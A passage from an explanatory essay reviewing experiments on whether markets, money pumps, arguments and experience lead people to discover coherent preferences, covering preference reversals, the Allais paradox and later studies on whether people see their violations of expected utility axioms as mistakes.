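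The same three economists then tested whether preference reversal fades along with the gap. In preference reversal, people usually choose the P bet (here an 81% chance of £4) but put a higher price on the $ bet (here a 19% chance of £18). The 175 participants traded in 33 groups of five or seven. They bought and sold each bet in separate six-round auctions, then chose directly between the two. Nobody saw a bet played out until the auctions were over.

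| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ask minus bid, $ bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average ask minus bid, P bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual reversals, using selling prices | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals, using selling prices | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversals, using buying prices | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals, using buying prices | 10 | 12 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank for both bets, but the total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices. Reversals became less lopsided with selling prices, but if traders had been correcting errors, the total should have fallen.

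Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two inconsistencies have different causes. Bargaining habits depend on misunderstanding the auction, so they should weaken as people learn how it works. But someone who understands the auction can still price the $ bet by starting from its £18 prize and adjusting too little for the low chance of winning it, and trading does nothing to alert her to this. The explanation also fits the one change in the reversals. A seller's bargaining habit should inflate her price for the $ bet more than for the P bet, because the larger prize leaves more room to exaggerate. Losing the habit would therefore make the usual reversals rarer among selling prices but not buying prices.

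They offer further evidence of an error that survived the auctions. In the last round, participants still valued the $ bet above its average payout of £3.42, at £4.14 as sellers and £3.61 as buyers. Most people avoid risk in direct choices, so many participants would presumably have preferred a certain £3.50 to the bet. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, and 99 of the 175 participants chose the $ bet over the safer P bet. Some of them may have liked long shots.

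In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, James Cox and David Grether (1996) found that reversals became less lopsided, and somewhat less common, when people priced the bets in repeated second-price selling auctions. But these auctions show sellers low prices, and asks in the experiment followed earlier prices. Because people's valuations of the $ bet can fall further than their valuations of the P bet, shaping alone could have removed some of the reversals.

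Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two further experiments with repeated auctions. They found little sign that people followed prices, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes. The right amount of market experience eliminated the usual reversals, but more experience produced the opposite reversal, in which people chose the $ bet but put a higher price on the P bet.

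Reactions to losing could explain this sequence. A $ bet loses most of the time, so someone who lowers her price for it after each loss will keep lowering it. At first this corrects a price that was too high to fit her choice, but further losses will push the price down even after the two agree. An experimenter who ended the auctions when prices matched choices would have found consistent traders and might well have concluded that they had discovered their preferences.

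### Forced losing trades

Markets could also teach consistency by making inconsistent people poorer. Dora, for example, chose the P bet over the $ bet but priced the P bet at £8 and the $ bet at £11. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, an experimenter can sell her the $ bet for £11, exchange it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buy the P bet back for £8. She ends up with no bet and £3 less than she started with, and the experimenter can repeat this series of trades, which economists call a money pump.

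Chu and Chu (1990) put people through trades like these in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Participants whose choices and prices were inconsistent had to complete the cycle and take the loss. They quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters could not exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets.

Later experiments found that the lesson carries over to other choices. According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found fewer reversals even in imaginary choices where nobody could lose money, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007) got similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, so people can apparently learn to avoid reversals without losing anything.

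These results show that people can remove their reversals when someone demonstrates the problem clearly enough. It is less clear that they discovered what the bets were worth to them. Participants mostly became consistent by lowering their prices for $ bets, and after the later training they also put lower values on other long shots. They may have realised that they had been overpricing long shots, or they may have learned a rule, such as "don't put a high price on anything unlikely", which would protect them from the pump whatever they thought of the bets. Dora could escape the pump just as well by keeping her prices and choosing the $ bet instead.

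People rarely learn this way in ordinary markets. Loomes and colleagues point out that most people meet a transparent money pump only in a confidence trick, and that they protect themselves with simple habits that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Professional traders profit from inconsistent prices and, in doing so, help to bring those prices into line. But shoppers feel the effects only indirectly, because nobody repeatedly sells them things and buys them back for less. Chu and Chu's experiment is therefore better evidence about what people could learn from a money pump than about what they learn from shopping.

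### Shaping without discipline

Market discipline and shaping often predict the same change, so economists have looked for situations in which only one can operate. Tufano compared separate markets for the same unpleasant task. After tasting a sample, his 200 participants, in 32 markets of five or seven people, stated how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. Those who asked for less than the market price drank the mixture immediately. Each market ran for six rounds.

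Since Tufano assigned people to markets at random, the discovered preference hypothesis predicts that the markets' averages will not drift apart. In the first round, the averages did not differ significantly, and differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asks. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, as asks had become more similar within each market and the markets' averages had moved apart.

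Tufano also estimated that asks moved about 77% of the way towards the previous price each round. This figure is less convincing, because someone who asks for too much by accident in one round will usually ask for less in the next, which looks like a movement towards the price even if she ignores it. The divergence between markets is harder to dismiss, but the experimenters ranked everyone's asks on a blackboard, so participants may have been influenced by each other as well as by the price.

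In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) almost completely removed market discipline from their experiment. Their 204 participants each took part in up to three median-price selling auctions of eight rounds, and nobody saw a lottery played out until the end.

In one part of the experiment, traders in the same market owned different lotteries, and nobody knew what the others owned. The "low" lottery paid £9 with a 20% chance and £2 otherwise, an average of £3.40. The "high" lottery paid £14 with an 80% chance and £7 otherwise, an average of £12.60. One trader in each market had a lottery that paid either £7 or £9. The computer did not let anyone ask for more than her lottery's larger prize or less than its smaller one. In each market, fewer than half the traders owned the low lottery and fewer than half owned the high one, so these limits guaranteed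 a price between £7 and £9.

Suppose Dora owns the low lottery, which is worth £3.50 to her, and the price is £7.70. She sells at a large profit whether she asks for £3.50 or £6, so she has no mistake to learn from. Most owners of the low lottery were in this position, and 93% of them sold in at least six of the first seven rounds. Owners of the high lottery faced the reverse situation and almost never sold.

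Asks still moved towards the price. The average ask for the low lottery rose from £4.64 in the first round to £5.67 in the eighth. In control markets, where everyone owned the low lottery, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. The average ask for the high lottery fell from £10.91 to about £10, while the control group's barely changed. Random error can't explain this, because the average ask for the low lottery rose even though nearly all its owners were selling.

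A defender could suggest that participants treated the price as evidence of what the gamble was worth. Someone unsure how to value a gamble might reasonably wonder why other people want £8 for theirs, especially if she assumes they all own the same one. But the price was misleading, and nothing in the market gave her a reason to stop relying on it.

Isoni and colleagues noticed that high prices pulled asks up more than low prices pulled them down. One explanation they consider is that people dislike a bad deal, so a seller who expects a price of £8 holds out for more than the lottery would otherwise be worth to her. Her preference might then be clear, but it would be partly about the price, so the market could not reveal a valuation independent of the price.

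### The traders who set the price

Defenders of market discipline can fairly reply to much of this evidence that they need only the market price to be right, not every trader's valuation. Suppose five traders value a lottery at £3, £4, £5, £7 and £9. The person who values it at £9 might ask for £12 forever, because a price of £5 never gives her a reason to change. Exactly two traders sell, provided no two asks are the same. If the price rises above £5, at least one of the three people who value the lottery at £5 or less is missing a profitable sale. If it falls below £4, at least one of the two sellers values the lottery at £4 or more and is selling at a loss. Market discipline therefore keeps giving someone a reason to change her ask until the price is between £4 and £5, close to the £5 it would be if everyone asked for exactly her valuation.

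Prices also help to rule out shaping. If all the traders in a median-price auction move their asks part of the way towards the last price, the median ask doesn't change, and neither does the price. This assumes that only the last price is shifting their asks, so it doesn't rule out the influence of expectations that traders bring from elsewhere.

The buying–selling gap supports the defenders. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, the average gap among the traders who set the prices fell over six rounds from £1.65 to £0.20 for the $ bet and from £0.38 to £0.15 for the P bet. Neither final gap was significantly different from zero among these traders, but both remained significant among participants as a whole, as market discipline predicts.

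The evidence on preference reversal is less favourable to them. A whole market shows the usual reversal if most of its traders choose the P bet but the $ bet has the higher price. With selling prices, the number of markets showing this reversal fell from 10 of the 33 to three, but with buying prices it rose from five to eight. These numbers are too small to settle much, so the researchers also looked at the individuals closest to setting the price, those whose selling prices for both bets were within 50p of the market price. These traders were no more consistent than participants as a whole. By the last round, 29% of them made the usual reversal and 8% made the opposite one, compared with 24% and 11% of all participants.

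Isoni and colleagues tested the reply more directly by restoring market discipline. After the mixed markets, they put the owners of the low lottery into new markets with each other. Most of them could no longer sell, and those who asked for too much missed profitable sales. The average ask fell to £5.35 before anyone had seen a new price, which suggests that the traders had some sense that their earlier asks were too high. The market price then fell from £5.53 in the first round to £4.42 in the eighth, compared with a final price of £3.68 in the control markets. For the high lottery, the final price was 60p below the control price. With only 12 markets in each group, these differences from the control prices were only just statistically significant.

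In another part of the experiment, they influenced people's expectations before trading began. Everyone owned a lottery with a 5% chance of £50 and a 95% chance of £1, and predicted the price in another group by choosing a range from a list. One list went down from "£20 or more", and the other went up from £1–£2 to "£5.10 or more". People who saw the higher ranges predicted higher prices and asked for more for their own lotteries. The average market price in the first round was £10.19 for those groups and £6.90 for the others. After eight rounds, the prices were £6.33 and £4.38, and the difference was still significant.

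Prices were still falling when the experiment ended after eight rounds, so eight may have been too few. Isoni and his co-authors fitted a simple curve to the prices and estimated that they would settle at £6.35 in one set of markets and £4.75 in the other. These estimates depend on the choice of curve, so they are only weak evidence of what would happen in a longer experiment, but they give no sign that the two sets of prices were about to converge.

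They suggest that people have underlying preferences, but imprecise ones. Dora may know that a lottery is worth between £4 and £6 to her, but not exactly how much. If she asks for £8 and the price is £7, she can tell that she has missed a good sale, and she will lower her asking price. But if she asks for £5.80 and the price is £5.50, she doesn't know whether she should have sold, so she has no clear mistake to correct.

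This would explain why discipline removed only part of the effect of earlier prices. Part of the discovered preference hypothesis would also still hold, since experience would bring people's asks back into a range that reflects what they want. Within that range, though, people have no more exact preference for the market to reveal. If five traders like Dora all have a range of £4 to £6, their price could settle at £5.90 after a run of high prices or at £4.10 after a run of low ones, without any of them making a mistake she could recognise.

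## Whether people see their violations as mistakes

Violations of expected utility theory are easier to recognise than a slightly wrong asking price, because an experimenter can put two conflicting choices side by side. Dora may decide that one of her two conflicting answers about £40 was wrong, or she may stand by both.

If people correct their violations once they see them, the corrected choices arguably express underlying preferences that the first choices did not. A defender of the discovered preference hypothesis can less easily explain a violation as an oversight when the person stands by it. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) defines a mistake as a violation that the person would not have made had she known she was violating the axiom. Under this definition, economists can ask her which principles she wants to follow and check her choices against them.

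### Savage's hundred tickets

Leonard Savage made the best-known correction of a violation. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais gave him a pair of choice problems, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. After thinking it over, he changed one answer and said he had corrected an error. He admitted that preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

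A different way of writing the problems down changed his mind. It describes each option as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. With Allais's prizes in millions of francs, the options look like this.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First problem, riskier | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second problem, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
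| Second problem, riskier | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each problem, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes, and tickets 1–11 offer the same choice in both problems. He decided that both answers should therefore depend only on whether he preferred the smaller prize for certain or ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He preferred the certain prize, so he switched to the safer option in the second problem.

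His argument needs four premises.

- Only one ticket wins, so nobody ever receives two of the prizes in a row together.
- If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, the choice makes no difference to the prize.
- A ticket on which the choice makes no difference gives no reason to prefer either option.
- The sum of money is a complete description of what happens on each ticket.

The first two are facts about the lottery, but people can reasonably dispute the other two. Allais rejected the third. In the first problem, tickets 12–100 help make the safer option a guarantee of 100 million, whereas in the second problem neither option guarantees anything. Someone who values a guarantee therefore has a reason to play safe in the first problem that she lacks in the second. This reason depends on the whole row, so she won't find it by looking at any single ticket.

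In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann explain that Savage introduced his principle informally, as a dominance condition. Roughly, if one option is better on some tickets and just as good on all the others, it is better overall. This is hard to deny if a person can judge the prizes on tickets 1–11 without looking at the rest of the row, but Allais argued that she may not be able to.

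The fourth premise fails if winning nothing feels worse after a 99% chance of a fortune than after a 10% chance. A defender of Allais's choices could then treat the two disappointments as different outcomes, and the choices would no longer violate independence. But as with Erna's apple, redescribing outcomes this way could make almost any set of choices consistent, so independence would rule out almost nothing.

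Regret is a weaker excuse than disappointment for choosing differently in the two problems. In both, if she takes the riskier option and ticket 1 comes up, Savage's table shows that she has missed out on 100 million. Regret could explain the difference only if each option had its own draw, so that she never found out what the other would have paid.

### Choosing in stages

Another argument for independence spreads the choice over time. Suppose the organisers draw a ticket and first announce only whether it is between 1 and 11. If it isn't, the player gets 100 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. If it is, she chooses in both problems between a certain 100 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million.

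By the time she chooses, tickets 12–100 have been ruled out, so it seems she should choose the same way in both problems. If someone asks her for a plan before the announcement, it seems she should plan to do what she will want to do after it. A plan to take the gamble gives her the same chances as the riskier option in Allais's original problem, so she should value the two equally. If she accepts all three steps, she can't make Allais's combination of choices.

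Someone who accepts the first step but rejects the second can lose money. Suppose she prefers the riskier option in the second problem before the announcement, but would take the certain 100 million after it. She starts with the safer option and pays a franc to exchange it for the riskier one. If the ticket turns out to be between 1 and 11, she pays another franc to change back, and ends up with the 100 million she would have had without trading, minus two francs. If the ticket is higher than 11, she wins nothing with either option and has lost one franc.

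She can avoid this in two ways. She can foresee that she will change her mind and refuse the first exchange, which loses her no money but means giving up the plan she liked best. Or she can stick to her plan after the announcement. She would then be rejecting the first step of the argument, because she would be letting tickets that can no longer win affect her choice. A defender of independence will ask why events that did not happen should matter. She can answer that she chose the whole plan, including its 89% risk of winning nothing. The argument shows that violating independence has a disadvantage, but some people may think it worth accepting.

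Even a perfect argument for independence would not show that people obey it. In 1952 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman suggested that the appeal of the axioms was indirect evidence that people follow them, since people would not deliberately violate a principle they found appealing. Starmer objected in 2005 that endorsing a principle is different from acting on it, so economists need separate evidence that people act on the principles they endorse.

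### Accepting a rule and following it

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this link with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They turned six axioms into rules that could choose for a participant, and illustrated each one with coloured circles representing lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or choose themselves, and their decision could affect their earnings. To find out how many people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that would give the same person C rather than A.

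Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of the six axioms, while an average of 11% accepted the opposites. For independence, 83% accepted the axiom and 14% accepted its opposite. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked from earlier experiments because they tend to produce violations. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people violated the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had turned down 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starmer was right to ask for the missing evidence, and the evidence from this experiment contradicts Friedman and Savage.

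Acceptance also depends on how the experimenter presents the rules, since sensible rules may look better next to their absurd opposites. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". Their main sample was 237 people, mostly students, in Bonn. The most popular rule was dominance, which 83% accepted. It picks an option that has at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching some sums. Fewer people accepted transitivity (68%) or a rule that treats two lotteries alike if they have the same prizes and probabilities (54%).

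Only 40% accepted branch independence. Under this rule, if two options share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both options must not change the choice. Allais's best-known pair of problems tests this rule, so most of these participants did not want the rule that Savage had used to correct himself. Those who accepted a rule were again no better at following it, violating it in 41% of cases, compared with 39% for those who had not accepted it.

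Some people may accept a rule only because they aren't paying attention. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, repeated part of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment online with 451 Americans. They used a single rule about menus: a person who chooses an option from three must still choose it when one of the other two is removed. Ben's choices in the canteen break this rule. Of the participants, 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both.

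### What people change when they see a conflict

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball divided independence into six premises, each simple enough for people to judge without help, so they did not explain any axioms. Several of the premises are similar to steps in the argument about choosing in stages. The 596 participants, all Cornell University students, made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers presented the same investments in seven ways, for example as a tree with two stages of chance and as a single list of final probabilities.

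When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed her both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. She could change either choice, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure. Between their first choices and the end of the second session, their inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Cycles like Carla's fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%.

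When the researchers showed students pairs of their choices that conflicted, the students made them consistent 46% of the time, but they made pairs that already agreed inconsistent only 1.9% of the time. So the students were not just changing answers because someone had asked them to think again.

One premise did not gain support: that a person should make the same later choice whether or not she turned down a safe investment to reach it. Students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction names a neighbouring premise as the exception, but the detailed results point to this one.) Some people apparently think that what they could have had should matter, and a defender of Allais's choices would say the same in reply to the argument about choosing in stages.

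It is less clear that the students were discovering preferences they already had. When the researchers asked students why they had changed a choice, 46% of the answers were "I made a mistake when I first chose" and 38% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms. But taken literally, the second describes a change in preferences, so only the first fits the discovered preference hypothesis.

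The second session provides a better test. If revision reveals a preference the student already had, her revised choices should agree between sessions more often than her first choices do. Agreement was only slightly higher for revised choices, at 72.2% compared with 68.1% for first choices. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. So the students were not just picking at random how to make their answers consistent, but their consistency improved much more within each session than between the two.

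When a participant's choices broke a rule she had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her the conflict and let her change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Across all six axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

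The evidence is much weaker for the independence axiom. The researchers ran a second experiment on it with 500 people online. Here is what participants in both experiments did after breaking a rule they had accepted.

| Rule | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
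| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Under the opposite rule, someone who prefers soup to salad would have to order salad whenever the canteen will roll a die to decide whether she gets her order or pasta. Nobody has offered a good argument for choosing like this. Yet online, people changed their choices to fit this rule at the same rate as they did for independence, 31%. Some participants seem to follow whichever rule they are shown. The comparison isn't perfect, because the few people who accepted an absurd rule may have been less careful than the rest. But if people change their choices this often to fit an absurd rule, the same rate for independence is poor evidence that they had recognised a mistake.

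Bayle and colleagues reanalysed all six axioms from the laboratory experiment, allowing for some participants having many more violations than others. Participants were reliably more likely to change their choices for a real axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about menus. Their own experiment confirmed the result for menus. On average, participants who had broken the menu rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. The effect was much smaller than in the original experiment, but in the direction one would expect if people thought they had made a mistake.

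Savage's story also suggests that the people who think hardest should be the most likely to correct themselves. In the online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested participants' ability to resist tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that careful thought leads people back to independence.

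### Hearing the case for each side

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tried to settle the dispute between Savage and Allais with an experiment on 29 people. After the participants had answered a version of Allais's problems, those who had violated Savage's principle read his argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. They then answered the problems again, and violating the principle was still the most common response.

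The result was suggestive at best, because the study had so few people and used only imaginary money. As Herweg and colleagues note, Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed it in a larger experiment with real payments. In their 2024 paper, 147 participants in Germany saw each option as a strip of 100 numbered tickets, similar to Savage's table. Tickets 26–100 paid the same under both options. Sixty participants (41%) made inconsistent choices, though violations should have been rare from the start if this layout made the logic of independence obvious.

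After reading the arguments, 61 participants violated the principle, including 33 who had previously obeyed it. Another 32 switched from violating it to obeying it. Before the arguments, Allais's pattern and its opposite were about equally common among violators. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to violate the principle. They also describe his argument as more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But more people read Allais's argument, and it persuaded a smaller share of them, 31 of 87 (36%) compared with 32 of 60 (53%) for Savage's. Savage's figure includes people who had made the opposite of Allais's choices, which nobody had given them a reason to make.

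A safer conclusion is that both arguments persuade many people. This is a problem for anyone who treats a considered choice as the underlying preference. If the 32 people persuaded by Savage discovered what they really wanted, then by the same reasoning so did the 31 persuaded by Allais. In a separate experiment, Kruse found that people were as likely to switch when they read both arguments as when they read only the one against their choice, which suggests that they weren't just giving way to whatever they had read last.

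### What counts as intentional

Herweg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that people mean to violate the axioms, but it depends heavily on how they count. They displayed most of their lotteries so that participants could see what each option would pay on the same draw. One pair looked like this:

| Option | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
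| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is the better choice under the dominance rule. A person who hates regret might knowingly break this rule and take the second, because with the first she has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have given her €30.

Participants later reviewed every rule together with all the choices related to it, including those that already agreed with it. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. Of the cases they examined, 25% were clearly one or the other, and about 70% of these were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The split is the same in the version that Herweg, Hippel and colleagues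 (2024) published two years earlier.

They then recalculated the figures using only people who had accepted the rule at the start, which is closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach.

| Rule | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, those who first accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Same prizes and probabilities | 75% | 45% |
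| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

About 30 percentage points of each result therefore come from people who never wanted the rule. Including them is reasonable because someone who rejects a principle and then breaks it has not obviously made a mistake. But the researchers treat participants who broke a rule and then changed nothing differently depending on whether they had accepted it. They count the violation as intentional if the participant had rejected the rule, but leave it out as unclear if she had accepted it. Tired or indifferent participants who change nothing can therefore add to the count of intentional violations but never to the count of mistakes.

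Herweg and colleagues reply that people did reconsider the rules, and that participants had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases. In the other 71%, they had not. A participant who turned down branch independence because she didn't understand it, and never looked at it properly again, would appear in the table as having deliberately rejected Savage's principle.

How the lotteries were displayed matters less. Another 112 people saw the same choices as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which don't show what the other option would have paid. No one violated dominance in this format, because it was easy to see which option was better. For the other three rules, the intentional share was between 71% and 87%, much as before.

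### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from combining different axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck's main figure covers six, and people are more willing to correct violations of some than of others. In their laboratory experiment, participants changed their choices in 78% of violations of the rule about menus and 66% of those of transitivity, but in only 34% of those of independence. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the experiments also differ on a single axiom, branch independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices in 12 of 22 violations of it and never dropped the rule, while in Bonn over 90% of the clear violations were intentional.

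Twenty-two violations are not many, and the two groups had also seen the rule alongside different material and faced different lotteries. When a rule is shown only as coloured circles, a person can't see what she might give up by following it. She may be happy to ignore whatever two options have in common until she finds that this includes an 89% chance of 100 million. Humphrey and Kruse's participants read arguments about the actual prizes they faced, so they could weigh the principle against the attraction of breaking it. But someone who judges a principle only in the problem where it is least attractive may not notice that she relies on it everywhere else.

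The pressure to look consistent varied too. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people only the cases in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted, which a participant might take as a hint that something needed fixing. Benjamin and colleagues' pairs of matching choices show that people do not change their answers just because a researcher asks about them. But those pairs contained no contradiction, so they cannot show how people react to learning that they have contradicted themselves. The opposite rules test this better, and the result is least reassuring for independence.

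Finally, the experiments gave people different ways to resolve a conflict. Humphrey and Kruse's participants had never accepted a principle, so they could only keep or change their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could drop a rule they had accepted, but those who had rejected a rule could not adopt it after seeing what it implied. An experimenter who lets people revise only their choices has assumed that the principle is not the mistake. Savage himself could have concluded from his choices in Paris that his axiom was too strong, rather than that the choices were mistaken.

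The case for treating corrected choices as underlying preferences is therefore fairly good for transitivity and consistency across menus, but much weaker for independence. Dohmen and Gerasimou found a similar contrast when people practised.

### Mistakes in tasks without risk

People can also fail to correct a mistake because they don't understand it. Bayle and colleagues suggest this is one reason violations of independence persist, since the axiom involves mixtures of lotteries that are hard to think about. They cite work on complexity, including a 2024 experiment in which the economist Ryan Oprea looked for mistakes without asking people to judge their own choices.

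Oprea compared lotteries with similar tasks that involve no risk. For example, a lottery might have 100 boxes, of which 10 contain $25 and the rest are empty, and the participant gets the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a "mirror", she gets the average of all the boxes for certain, so the mirror is worth exactly $2.50 to anyone who wants money. People typically overvalue lotteries with a small chance of a prize and undervalue those with a large chance, and economists usually attribute this to people's attitudes to risk. Oprea found similar patterns in how people valued the mirrors, where attitudes to risk can't matter.

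Unlike a lottery, a mirror has a correct price, so a wrong answer is a mistake whatever the participant says about it. If the same people misjudge lotteries and mirrors in the same way, their valuations of lotteries probably contain the same mistake. Many apparent attitudes to risk would then result from people simplifying a sum they found too hard or tedious to work out.

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn and several colleagues argued in a published critique that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors and priced them as if they were lotteries. When they looked only at people who had answered the comprehension questions correctly, the pattern remained for lotteries but largely disappeared for mirrors. A defender of Oprea can answer that misunderstanding a task is one of the effects of complexity, and that removing those who struggled leaves an unusually able group. But if people who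 price the mirrors correctly still overvalue long shots when the risk is real, difficulty with the arithmetic can't be the reason, and their valuations look more like preferences.

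## Why consistent choices can still mislead about preferences

Suppose Dora does have coherent preferences, and her choices have settled so that a single ranking fits them all. An observer who takes that ranking for her preferences can still be wrong. Dora may never have tried the option she would like best, or she may be mistaken about what her options are and how likely they are to pay off. The observer may also be mistaken about how her preferences lead to her choices.

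### Options she has never tried

A person who learns her tastes by trying things may stop too soon. In the 2017 version of *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig work out when this happens. The person in their model has fixed tastes but starts with only guesses about them. Each day a random selection of foods is available, and she spends her money on whatever she currently expects to enjoy most. She learns how much she likes a food only by eating it, and she never forgets. The model has three implications for a person with unlimited time.

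- She will learn her taste for every food that she does not expect to dislike.
- Her choices will stop costing her anything if, and only if, she really would dislike every food that she expects to dislike at the start.
- She will learn all her tastes if there is no food that she expects to dislike at the start.

Because the foods turn up at random, a food she mildly expects to like will eventually be the only appealing one on offer, and she will eat it. She never eats a food she expects to dislike, because she would rather go without. The lasting harm therefore comes from foods that she would enjoy but expects to dislike. Wrongly thinking that ham is worse than beef does her no harm if she would hate both.

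In real life, people usually have a decent option to fall back on, which makes it harder to discover what they like. If Dora can always have bread, she will try another food only if she expects to like it more than bread. Suppose she picks one food at each meal, and these are her expectations and her real tastes, in points.

| Food | What she expects | What it is worth to her | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
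| Fig | 80 | 60 | Tries it once and gives it up |
| Plum | 70 | 70 | Eats it whenever she can |
| Bread | 65 | 65 | Eats it when there are no plums |
| Quince | 55 | 75 | Never tries it |

Once she has tasted a fig, Dora eats plums when she can get them and bread when she can't. Her later choices will never violate the weak axiom. An observer would conclude that she likes plums best and prefers bread to quinces, but she would like quinces best. Every time she eats bread with a quince on the menu, she gives up 10 points without knowing it.

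Her guesses were right on average at first, since she overrated figs by 20 points and underrated quinces by 20. Only the underestimate remains, so she ends up too pessimistic, as people in the model generally do.

Dora might try a quince out of curiosity, even though she expects to prefer bread, which is worth 65 points to her. If she thinks a quince is equally likely to be worth 35 or 75 points, eating one instead of bread would lose her 10 points on average. But there is a 50% chance she will discover a food that beats bread by 10 points at every later meal, so the experiment gains her an average of 5 points for each later chance to eat a quince. It is worthwhile if she expects at least three more chances. If she thinks a quince is worth either 50 or 60 points, however, it can't beat bread, and she has no reason to try it however long she expects to live. Looking ahead therefore helps people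 discover their preferences only if they realise that an untried food might be better than their usual one.

Other people can sometimes help reveal tastes that a person's own choices would have kept hidden, as when parents coax children into eating things they think they hate. Experience with similar foods can also help, but it can mislead. In one extension of the model, someone who expects to like bananas tries a plantain, dislikes it and gives up on bananas as well, not realising that bananas are much sweeter.

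The model also has an awkward implication for the view that people discover their attitudes to risk by gambling. If Dora values a lottery at the average of what its outcomes are worth to her, then once she has tried eating one orange and eating two, she knows what a coin toss between them is worth without practising on coin tosses. If she weights probabilities in some other way, she has more to learn, and she can learn it only from lotteries. So on this account, she can learn something new about her tastes from practice with gambles only if she doesn't yet know how much she likes the prizes, or if expected utility theory is wrong about her.

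### An experiment with made-up fruit

In an online experiment reported in the 2019 version of *Preference Discovery*, the three economists tested how much people explore. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, the 646 participants divided a small budget between bread, which was always available and worth 65 points, and a random selection from ten fictitious fruits. The economists gave each fruit a fixed value between 50 and 80 points for each person, and converted the points to money at the end. Participants started with a guess at each value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. After buying a unit of a fruit, participants saw its true value.

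| At the end of the experiment | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every food | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every food better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Had tried everything that looked better than bread, but not everything that was | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Average share of possible points earned in the last round | 90.7% | 95.4% |

The people in the third row are in Dora's position with the quince. About a third of participants were in this position even when they had twice as long to explore. Some of them might have experimented later if the game had continued. The share fell to about 12% when the researchers counted only people who had also tried every fruit that could conceivably have been worth a gamble.

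As the model predicts, participants became pessimistic about the fruits they had not tried. Their guesses were right on average in the first round, but by round 20 they underrated these fruits by an average of 15 points.

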